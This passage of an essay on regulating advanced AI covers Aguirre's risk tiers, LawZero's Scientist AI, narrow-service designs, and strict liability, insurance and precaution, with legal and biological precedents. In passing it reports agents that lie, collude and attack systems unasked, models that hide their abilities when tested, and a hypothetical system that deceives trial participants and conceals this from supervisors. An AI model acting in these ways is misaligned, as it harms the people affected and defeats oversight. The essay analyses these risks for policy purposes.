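| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A *safety case* is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. The prohibition in RT-4 would last until countries agreed to raise the limit on computation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recommends similar tiers and compares them to the way US law classifies drugs.

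Aguirre's RT-3 allows a system with all three properties if its developer can guarantee that the risk is low. By a guarantee he means a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. So although his description of superhuman general-purpose AI as "inherently uncontrollable" sounds like a reason for a permanent ban, he holds the systems view only for the present and leaves open the possibility that someone could show the residual risk is acceptable.

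He would also make the developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm however careful they had been. The law already treats owners of wild animals this way. A victim could recover the full damages from any company responsible, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which it usually pays only if it was at fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. Systems that used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow would also qualify for ordinary liability.

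The tiers would have far more effect now than when Aguirre published them in March 2025. He classed GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy. The leading models of late 2026 match experts in many subjects and work as agents. They probably belong in RT-3, so a government that adopted the tiers today would regulate products that millions of people already use.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that is general and intelligent but not autonomous. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces the misbehaviour of recent agents to their training. Training an agent to imitate human writing can pass on the writers' goals, and rewarding it for results or approval can create others. Bengio thinks a different way of training could correct this.

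Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build *Scientist AI*, his alternative to AI agents. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent needs some means of acting, some goals and some intelligence. They want to restrict the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

The central component of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns a probability, such as 5%. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how the Predictor's designers hope to stop it from acquiring goals.

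The Predictor's training data presents measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it. An ordinary language model that reads many stories about robots resisting shutdown may learn to behave like the robots. The Predictor should learn only that people write such stories, and try to explain why they do.

The designers also make sure that training never depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. To illustrate the problem this avoids, LawZero describes a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. The Predictor would be scored against a fixed set of data that its answers cannot change, so it would gain nothing by influencing events.

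Finally, separate software releases or withholds each answer. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, so the software withholds it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the best estimates that the data allow. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

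probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where it would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

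0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. They are right to say so, because a hidden goal would be a shared cause of all the errors. If one Predictor in a million had such a goal and made every error because of it, the share would be at least one in a million. Their better argument is that training never rewards such a goal, so nothing pushes the Predictor towards one. That is plausible but needs testing on real systems.

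The argument covers only the danger that the Predictor itself has hidden goals. It does not address ordinary errors, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds with the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data labelling must achieve but do not give a finished method for it.

*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, which will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI therefore has a design, a conditional safety argument and funding, but the public has not yet seen it compete with the agents it might replace.

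Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block actions that seem too risky. In safety engineering terms, this use is an added precaution rather than a substitution, because the dangerous agents would still be there. If it worked well enough, it would support the view that the risk from those agents lies in missing precautions.

### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, in which a large collection of specialised services would provide the benefits of general intelligence. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop and test new services. Each would have a limited task and limited resources. Together they could do almost anything people wanted from a general agent, but no single system would need broad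 goals of its own.

Aguirre cites it as a way to build powerful AI whose work people can still follow. In a hospital, for instance, one service could read scans, a second check for dangerous drug combinations, and a third draft a treatment plan for a doctor to approve. The services would exchange messages that people could read, even though this might be less efficient. No component would come close to having all three dangerous properties, although the whole collection would be general and highly capable.

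The safety of this arrangement depends on how the services are connected. If the hospital replaced the doctor with a program that approved the plans, the services together would gain autonomy, even though no individual service had changed. A regulator who inspected the services one at a time would miss this increase in autonomy.

Commercial development in 2026 has only partly followed Drexler's model. Companies divide large jobs among teams of AI agents, but the agents usually run on general models, so each could do far more than its assigned part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their tasks with one another and worked together on something nobody had asked for. Dividing work among many systems is therefore safe only if each one is narrow and somebody controls what passes between them.

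Aguirre notes that some of the most capable AI is narrow, and that the cost of running large models already encourages companies to make smaller, more specialised ones. He expects limits on computation to strengthen this trend, because developers could no longer improve a product just by making its model bigger.

### Whether tools stay tools

A program that only rates chess moves is a tool. If someone adds a line of code that always plays the highest-rated move, the result is a chess player that plays to win, even though the original program has not changed.

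The same change would work on a perfectly honest Predictor. A user could write a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, asks how likely each one is to make the user rich, carries out the best one and starts again. The Predictor would have no goals, but the combination would act as an agent with a goal the user wrote down. If disabling a security system were the action most likely to succeed, the Predictor would give it the highest probability and the program would carry it out.

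Bengio's design would still be an improvement, because people could read the goal in the program instead of having to guess what training put into a neural network. The guardrail is also supposed to block harmful actions, but a thief who copied the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, accepts that the system could acquire the properties of an agent, either because someone modified it or by accident. LawZero itself now wants to build agents around the Predictor, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as a current research direction.

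Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy already includes any system that people can *easily* turn into one that performs long tasks without much supervision. By this standard, a powerful Predictor might belong in RT-3 even though it only answers questions. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests weakening its ability to plan or training it to avoid questions about what to do, though either would also make it less useful.

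Companies have a strong reason to move from tools to agents. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and a tool does eight hours of that work instantly. The analyst can now produce five times as many reports, but making the tool faster won't raise that number, because each report still needs two hours of a person's time. With an agent that does the whole job, the company can produce as many reports as it can pay for in computing power, and it no longer needs the analyst.

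Aguirre thinks AI companies are competing for a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year, which they hope to win by replacing workers, not just helping them. He therefore relies on liability and law to keep developers from building systems with this combination of properties. Without such rules, a developer that sold only tools would probably lose customers to one that sold agents, and the leading developers have already chosen agents.

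### What people would give up

People might not lose much mathematics by doing without general agents, though long proofs do require a system that can try an approach, detect that it has failed and try another. The Predictor could estimate whether a proposed step was likely to be true, but something else would have to direct the search. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a good sketch of a proof could raise the probability the Predictor assigns to a conjecture.

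A program that finds mathematical proofs could be narrow, with access to nothing except mathematical statements. It would be autonomous and highly intelligent in its field, which puts it in RT-2. A simple, separate program could then check the finished proof, so mathematicians wouldn't have to trust the system that found it. Few other subjects have such a reliable way to check results.

Medicine is a harder case. AlphaFold shows how much a narrow tool can do, and Aguirre says it used only about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. LawZero expects Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses to medical researchers. Aguirre wants to give such tools to existing scientists, but grants that some cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost".

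The size of that loss depends on what slows research down. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three in the laboratory and seven in trials on patients. A tool that halved the laboratory work would bring the total to eight and a half years. An agent that reduced the laboratory work to almost nothing would bring it to about seven. The agent would save only a year and a half more than the tool, despite being far more capable, because patients' bodies would respond no faster in the trials. These figures are invented, and an agent might do better by finding drugs that people with tools would never have thought of.

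Aguirre adds that people can wait until developers know how to build general agents safely, and that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This is true of humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the wait would miss those rewards. Still, the possible benefits of superintelligence are a poor argument against a ban when narrower systems could provide most of them.

### Three ways to mark the dangerous kind

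A law needs a test that inspectors can apply. Lawmakers could define the dangerous kind of AI by the computing power used to train it, by its measured ability, or by traits such as self-improvement. Each test would cover some safe systems and miss some dangerous ones. The systems in this table are hypothetical.

| Test | A system it would wrongly catch | A system it would wrongly miss |
|---|---|---|
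| Computing power | An enormous climate model that can only forecast | A superintelligence trained by a more efficient method |
| Measured ability | A system that outscores experts on every exam but cannot act | An agent that hides its abilities during tests |
| Traits | A spam filter that retrains itself every night | A model that designs its successor while an employee approves each step |

Computing power is a useful thing to limit because inspectors can measure it before the system exists. Advanced chips are scarce, and a handful of companies make them. Aguirre's limit would also allow most narrow systems. By his figures, AlphaFold's developers could have used about five million times as much computation without exceeding it. But the limit applies to any model, so a big enough climate model would exceed it, and Scientist AI might eventually do so too, since its accuracy should improve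 with more computation.

The larger problem is that the limit would age badly. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at the same rate, after five years they would need only

1 / 2.5⁵ ≈ 0.01

of the computation. A system that now requires 10²⁷ FLOP would then require about 10²⁵, and its developer could train it legally. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as methods improved, though somebody would first have to notice the improvement. He does close one loophole. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and his accounting rules add the large model's computation to the small one's total.

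Measured ability is closer than computing power to what people fear. Aguirre says computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. But examiners can't test a system until somebody has built it, and by then its developer has spent a lot of money and wants to sell it, and a thief may want to steal it. Aguirre calls building systems first and judging their safety afterwards "a dangerous road". The tests may also mislead, since the AI Security Institute has found that models increasingly show signs of recognising when people are testing them. Even an accurate result may soon be out of date, because better software around a model can make it much more capable without any new training.

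A rule about traits targets the ways AI might go wrong. Aguirre would forbid systems that replicate and evolve, improve themselves autonomously, are designed to escape confinement, or are deliberately deceptive. Some of these bans are easy to support, since hardly anyone has a good reason to build an AI designed to escape. Autonomous self-improvement is much harder to define. Read literally, the rule covers a harmless spam filter that retrains itself. A developer could also avoid the rule by having an employee approve each change a model made to its successor. The improvement would then no longer be autonomous, even if the employee didn't understand the changes and the approval gave no protection. This gap is the most worrying one, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

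Failing to catch a superintelligence is a worse mistake than wrongly catching a climate model, because it may lead to human extinction, while the climate model's developers would lose only time and money applying for an exemption. That is a reason to inspect all systems above a low threshold of computing power, and then to use tests of ability and traits to decide which may go ahead. Exemptions for harmless systems would have to be quick and cheap, or the law would stop many of the tools that are supposed to make a ban on superintelligence bearable.

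## Choosing between required care, liability and prohibition

Lawmakers who consider a kind of AI dangerous can require its developers to take care, make them pay for the harm they do, or forbid them to build it. According to economists who study accident law, which rule makes sense depends mainly on how much harm would remain after developers had taken care.

### Doing something carefully and doing it less

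People can make a dangerous activity safer by being more careful or by doing less of it. Drivers, for example, can raise their *care level* by slowing down near a school or lower their *activity level* by staying at home. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the law often controls care levels but neglects activity levels.

Under a *negligence* rule, people pay for harm they cause only if they were careless, while under *strict liability* they pay however careful they were. Suppose even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe those pedestrians nothing, so they can ignore that danger when deciding whether to drive, even for a trip they barely value. Under strict liability, they will drive only if the trip is worth more to them than the harm they can expect to pay for.

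For businesses, the difference appears in prices. Careful taxi firms that don't pay for accidents can leave the cost out of their fares, so people take too many taxis. If the firms had to pay, fares would rise and people would take fewer taxis. Similarly, an AI company that had to pay for all the harm its agents did would charge more for them, and some customers would decide that a job wasn't worth giving to an agent.

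Prohibition sets the permitted amount of an activity at zero. If care removes nearly all the danger, the amount of activity hardly affects safety, and a rule requiring care is enough. But if a lot of danger remains even with care, the main question is how much of the activity to allow, which a rule about care doesn't address.

### A worked example

An activity is worth doing only if its benefit exceeds the lowest attainable value of

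cost of care + probability of an accident × loss from an accident.

The second part of the sum is the expected harm that remains. Extra care usually costs more but reduces that harm, so the right amount of care is the amount that makes the total smallest.

Suppose that running a certain system brings a benefit of 100. Without care, there is a 5% chance of an accident. Care costing 30 cuts the chance to 0.2%. (The figures are invented, and the unit could be a thousand dollars.)

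If an accident would cost 10,000, the expected harm without care is 500, far more than the benefit. With care, the total is

30 + 0.002 × 10,000 = 50.

The benefit is twice that, so a government should require the care and let the system run.

If an accident would cost 1,000,000, the total with care is

30 + 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,030.

The benefit left after paying for care is 70, so people should accept at most 70 in expected harm. The precautions work equally well in both cases, but the residual risk is 20 for the smaller accident and 2,000 for the larger one. The company should therefore switch the system off in the second case. By the test for where a risk lies, the risk of the smaller accident lies in missing precautions and that of the larger one in the system itself.

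The company's own choice depends on what it has to pay. Under a negligence rule, it spends 30 on care, keeps 70 and continues, however large the accident might be. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 2,000 for the larger accident, so it stops.

But suppose the company owns only 10,000. It can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay 0.002 × 10,000 = 20, and it acts as if the accident were a hundred times smaller than it is.

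| Loss from an accident | Best for society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Run it with care | Company runs it with care | Company runs it with care |
| 1,000,000, and the company can pay | Stop | Company runs it with care | Company stops |
| 1,000,000, but the company owns 10,000 | Stop | Company runs it with care | Company runs it with care |

Of the three rules, only prohibition gives the right result in the last row. Lawyers would call the company in that row *judgment-proof*, meaning that it could not pay the damages it owed. Every AI developer is judgment-proof against human extinction, because none could pay for it and nobody would be left to sue.

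### Where expected values mislead

Shavell's model makes the simplifying assumptions that people care only about average results and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Shavell notes that some of its conclusions also fail for losses that money cannot compensate, such as death from food poisoning. The worst harms from AI are even harder to fit into the model's calculations.

Averages are a good guide for someone who faces the same risk many times. A firm with 10,000 delivery vans will have roughly the average number of crashes each year and can budget for them. Humanity can go extinct only once, so it has no later attempts over which to average the loss. One can still enter extinction in the formula as a very large loss, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the number chosen for that loss.

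Often nobody knows the probability either. With a loss of 1,000,000, the system in the example is worth running only if care brings the chance of an accident below 0.007%, or about one in 14,000. A developer who puts the chance at 0.005% and a critic who puts it at 0.05% would therefore disagree about whether to run it. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the chance was below 0.007%, they would need about 43,000 independent trials without an accident. Airlines can collect evidence on that scale, but nobody could do so for a superintelligence, because a single failure might end the trials.

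A simple comparison of costs and benefits can also leave out the option of waiting. Suppose experts think that the chance of an accident is either 0.001% or 0.011%, and that the two are equally likely. The expected harm is then either 10 or 110, which averages 60. Going ahead now is worth

100 − 30 − 60 = 10,

so it looks worthwhile. But suppose that a year of research would show which figure is right. If the chance turned out to be low, the developer would go ahead and gain 60. If it turned out to be high, the developer would give up and gain nothing. These average 30, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 20. This matters most when an accident is irreversible. If people could undo the damage, they might do better to start at once and learn from the result.

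When nobody knows the probability of harm, a great deal depends on who has to prove what. The *precautionary principle* is the best-known attempt to settle this. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but that version doesn't specify who must supply the evidence. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

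The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything. Banning a technology also carries risks, so supporters of a ban would have to prove that the ban itself was safe. A ban on superintelligence might lead to the deaths of patients whom the technology would have cured, and those deaths would also be irreversible.

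Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle can't mean avoiding all risk, but it is still reasonable to put the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would be much larger and harder to correct. A government that wrongly bans superintelligence can lift the ban later, after real losses, but one that wrongly allows it may never get the chance to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to make developers show that the risk is acceptable, as drug companies must, but not to demand certainty, which no evidence could supply.

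### Activities that stay dangerous under care

Courts dealt with residual risk long before economists gave them a formula. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a disused mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't known about the old workings and had not been careless, but he still had to pay. Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* quotes Justice Blackburn's rule that anyone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868 but confined the rule to unusual uses of land.

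English judges also tried to separate things that are dangerous in themselves from things dangerous only in certain circumstances, much as people now try to do with AI. *Dangerous things and the Non-Natural User of Land* (1929) collects their attempts, along with many judgments that ignored the distinction. One difficulty was that almost nothing is dangerous in every circumstance. Lord Dunedin pointed out that even a loaded gun doesn't fire until somebody pulls the trigger.

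American lawyers found a more practical test, based on how far care can reduce the risk. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, recommends strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes the two conditions in the Restatement's latest version. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. The standard example is blasting with dynamite, because even careful blasters sometimes throw rock where they didn't expect to.

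The first condition is close to the systems view, but a court that finds an activity abnormally dangerous doesn't stop it. The blaster may continue but must pay for the damage, which is sensible if the tunnel is worth more than the damage and the blaster has the money.

### The leak at Blue Island

The outcome of the leading American case on the doctrine depended on whether the danger came from the activity or from carelessness. On 2 January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. The car leaked at the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad's Blue Island freight yard near Chicago. The district judge, Moran, put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and the number of people evacuated at about 3,000. Nobody was hurt, but the state ordered the railroad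 to clean up the site, which cost just under $1 million.

The railroad sued Cyanamid and won in the district court, which held that shipping the chemical in bulk through a residential area was abnormally dangerous. Posner (1990) reversed that decision on appeal in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*.

Richard Posner, a judge who helped found the economic study of law, argued that negligence works well enough when care can eliminate the risk. When it can't, strict liability gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or reduce it, "perhaps to the vanishing point". His model case was a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden in the early nineteenth century, drawing a crowd that trampled the vegetables. Balloonists of the time couldn't reliably choose where to land, so the only way to protect the city's gardens was to fly somewhere else.

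Posner thought acrylonitrile was different. It doesn't corrode tanks, so he reasoned that carelessness must have caused the leak and that the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible. Rerouting the shipments wouldn't help much either, because American railway lines meet in big cities, and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track, with a greater chance of an accident. He suggested that the homes near the yard might be what was in the wrong place, like a house between airport runways.

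Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, approves of the result in the case but not the reasoning. He argues that a large residual risk makes the choice of rule more important but doesn't determine which rule is better, because victims can change their behaviour too. If drivers pay for every accident, pedestrians have less reason to avoid busy roads. Shavell had proved that no rule based on the harm done and the care each side took can get both activity levels right, since that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when restraining the people who create the danger matters more than restraining the victims. This is plainly true of the balloonist, since people wouldn't stop growing vegetables to avoid damage from balloons. It also seems true of a superintelligence, because people can't move out of its way. Victims of ordinary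 hacking by AI agents can do more to protect themselves, such as patching their software.

Later events also cast doubt on Posner's confidence that negligence would deal with the leak. When the case went back to the district court, Cyanamid offered evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the railroad could not win its negligence claim without a trial. Sykes points out that when several companies handle something, a victim may be unable to show which one was careless, even if one of them certainly was. Victims of AI agents could easily face the same difficulty, because one company may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may give it the wrong permissions.

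Bogus (2023), in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, complains that Posner's opinion has led courts to avoid the doctrine even for businesses that impose high risks on others. Courts were certainly reluctant by the end of the 1990s. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found that plaintiffs rarely succeeded. Judges usually decided, often without any evidence, that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and they expected the victim to prove otherwise. Judges thus tend to start from the view that the risk lies in missing precautions.

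Courts also tend to define the activity broadly. No amount of care can make a leaking petrol tank safe, but courts usually define the activity as storing petrol in tanks, which care can make safe. A court could likewise define the activity as "developing AI", which includes a lot of harmless work, rather than "running an agent that breaks into other companies' computers", which is dangerous however carefully somebody does it.

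### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that creating powerful systems that nobody understands is abnormally dangerous. He thinks courts should treat the most advanced AI like dynamite and make developers pay for the harm it causes, even if they followed the best practice of the day. That practice may not be good enough, since alignment is an unsolved problem. Anthony Aguirre would apply a similar rule to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

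Weil's main complaint about negligence law is that courts consider too narrow a range of precautions. If a driver in a large SUV runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer paper, says that current law likewise doesn't treat the decision not to build an AI system as a reasonable precaution.

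In theory, a court could ask whether the company should run the system at all. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the worked example with the million-unit accident, switching the system off would cost the company 70 and prevent an expected harm of 2,000, so it would be careless to keep running it. Sykes thinks nothing stops courts from reasoning like this, and they do sometimes require more care than is customary in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver counted as a breach of care, although tugs commonly went without one. But it is much easier for a court to require a radio on a tug than to forbid the tug from sailing, and Weil is probably right about what courts do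 in practice.

To accept Weil's argument, a court would have to find that a highly significant risk remains even with reasonable care, and recent accidents may not persuade it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls OpenAI's summer break-ins "a perfect example", because the company had tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But on Posner's reasoning, if OpenAI left out safeguards that would have worked, the break-ins came from carelessness, like the leak at Blue Island, and negligence is the right rule. Porcaro's claim that guardrails are bound to be imperfect is a better argument, because it concerns what care can't prevent. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property, and that stolen data is neither.

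The requirement that the activity be uncommon is another obstacle. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, which helps Weil's argument. But Shavell reports that an activity can count as common even if only one company does it, if it is pervasive in the community, as gas and electricity supply are. A developer could argue that AI is pervasive too. Shavell would abolish the requirement, which he found in no other country, because a dangerous activity doesn't become safer when more people take it up.

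State legislatures could avoid these difficulties by writing strict liability into law. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July that would do so for developers of the most advanced AI. The bill would also void any contract that made someone else cover a developer's liability.

### Paying for catastrophes that haven't happened

Strict liability still leaves the problem in the last row of the table, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging companies for such risks in advance through *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of a victim's compensation.

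In Weil's example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The court therefore awards each participant a further $20 million.

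The system's deception came to light while the harm was still small. Weil calls this a warning shot, and the proposal depends on how common warning shots are. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but if there are only ten, the limit falls to ten times that sum.

The company in the earlier example owns 10,000 and risks a loss of 1,000,000. If each warning shot cost it everything it owned, courts would need about 100 warning shots per catastrophe to charge it for the whole risk. Three per catastrophe would be enough to make this company stop, because it has so little to gain, but a company with more to gain would carry on.

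A system that behaved well until it could take over would give no warning shots, so the scheme is weakest against the danger that most worries supporters of a ban. The scheme could even make things worse. In a discussion of the summary, Weil agreed that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that cost them money without doing much to prevent the large one, and said that the formula for damages would have to allow for this. American law is another obstacle, since courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and none has yet based them on a disaster that didn't happen.

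Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer couldn't release a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. This amounts to a conditional prohibition, with an insurer deciding whether the developer has met the condition. An insurer has more reason for caution than a developer racing its rivals, but it couldn't pay damages for extinction either, and it has no more reason than the developer to worry about losses beyond what it can pay.

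Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers to make AI developers strictly liable up to a limit and require them to carry insurance, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers closely, because they would have too few past disasters to base premiums on. He also expects them to fund safety research. Insurers usually hesitate to fund it because their competitors benefit too, but to cover risks this large they would almost certainly have to pool their funds and stop competing. An organisation that the nuclear industry set up to police itself once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing ignored warnings to the board.

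Trout argues that a liability limit far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, only make them do less. Trout counts this against a higher limit, but society should want developers to do less if the remaining risk outweighs the benefit. Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability for nuclear power does not limit the harm. Weil rejects the nuclear arrangement as a model for AI. He says regulators at least know how to make reactors safe, but no set of rules would ensure safety for AI of unlimited capability "short of enforcing a global ban" above some threshold. He still prefers liability, but that concession comes close to the systems view.

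### What strict liability might discourage

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most thorough defence of negligence for advanced AI. It argues, among other things, that developers don't receive all the benefits of what they make. In the worked example with the smaller accident, care and the remaining harm come to 50 and the benefit is 100. Suppose the company can collect only 40 of that benefit from customers, and the rest goes to people who never pay it. Under strict liability the company would lose 10, so it would stop, and society would lose a net benefit of 50. Under negligence it would pay only the 30 for care, so it would carry on.

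Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, since excusing companies from liability for harm is a clumsy way to reward them. This is the better policy if governments can identify the benefits and are willing to pay. Without the subsidy, strict liability could stop useful systems. The objection is much weaker for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because the benefits that companies don't collect would have to be enormous to outweigh the expected harm.

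Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer that expects to be sued may avoid investigating its own systems or keep quiet about what it finds, and this worry is harder to answer. Society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks because outsiders can see so little of what they do. Liability could reduce the evidence that courts, insurers and regulators need. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments urgently need to give public bodies or neutral experts the power to check developers' work in advance. Until they do, he wants courts to improve negligence law, for example by letting a jury decide a case without further proof of carelessness when a model has behaved much as a criminal would.

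Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for AI in general, because an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. This objection is sound against a rule covering all AI, but Weil's proposal is aimed at the most advanced systems. Henderson also wants specific legislation for any AI activity that could be catastrophic. So the three scholars disagree about liability, but all accept that other kinds of law must supplement it when the possible harm is very large.

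### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists have twice had to choose between containing a dangerous kind of research and giving it up. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

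In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied. Berg and his co-signers wanted time to find out whether the experiments were dangerous. This was reasonable because a bacterium could not be recalled once it had spread through the population, and a delay of a few months would do little harm.

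About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk. This included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Weakening the bacteria removed part of the hazard without relying on researchers to follow safety procedures. The participants still advised against a few experiments, including some with genes from highly dangerous microbes, because they thought the available containment was inadequate.

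The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated and no harm appeared. By 1982 patients with diabetes could use human insulin made by altered bacteria, which a permanent ban on the research in 1974 would have prevented.

Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing while the residual risk is unknown and then replacing the pause with required care. It is weaker evidence that containment works. Most of the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so laboratories may have leaked altered bacteria many times without anyone noticing.

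### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists reached a different conclusion about another kind of organism. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

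In the journal *Science*, Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned that a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of most living things. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and this bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the usual shapes. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread largely unchecked. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project.

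The group decided against relying on containment. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without it, or somebody else might build a version without the safeguard. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is a conditional prohibition, with the burden of proof on those who want to create the bacteria.

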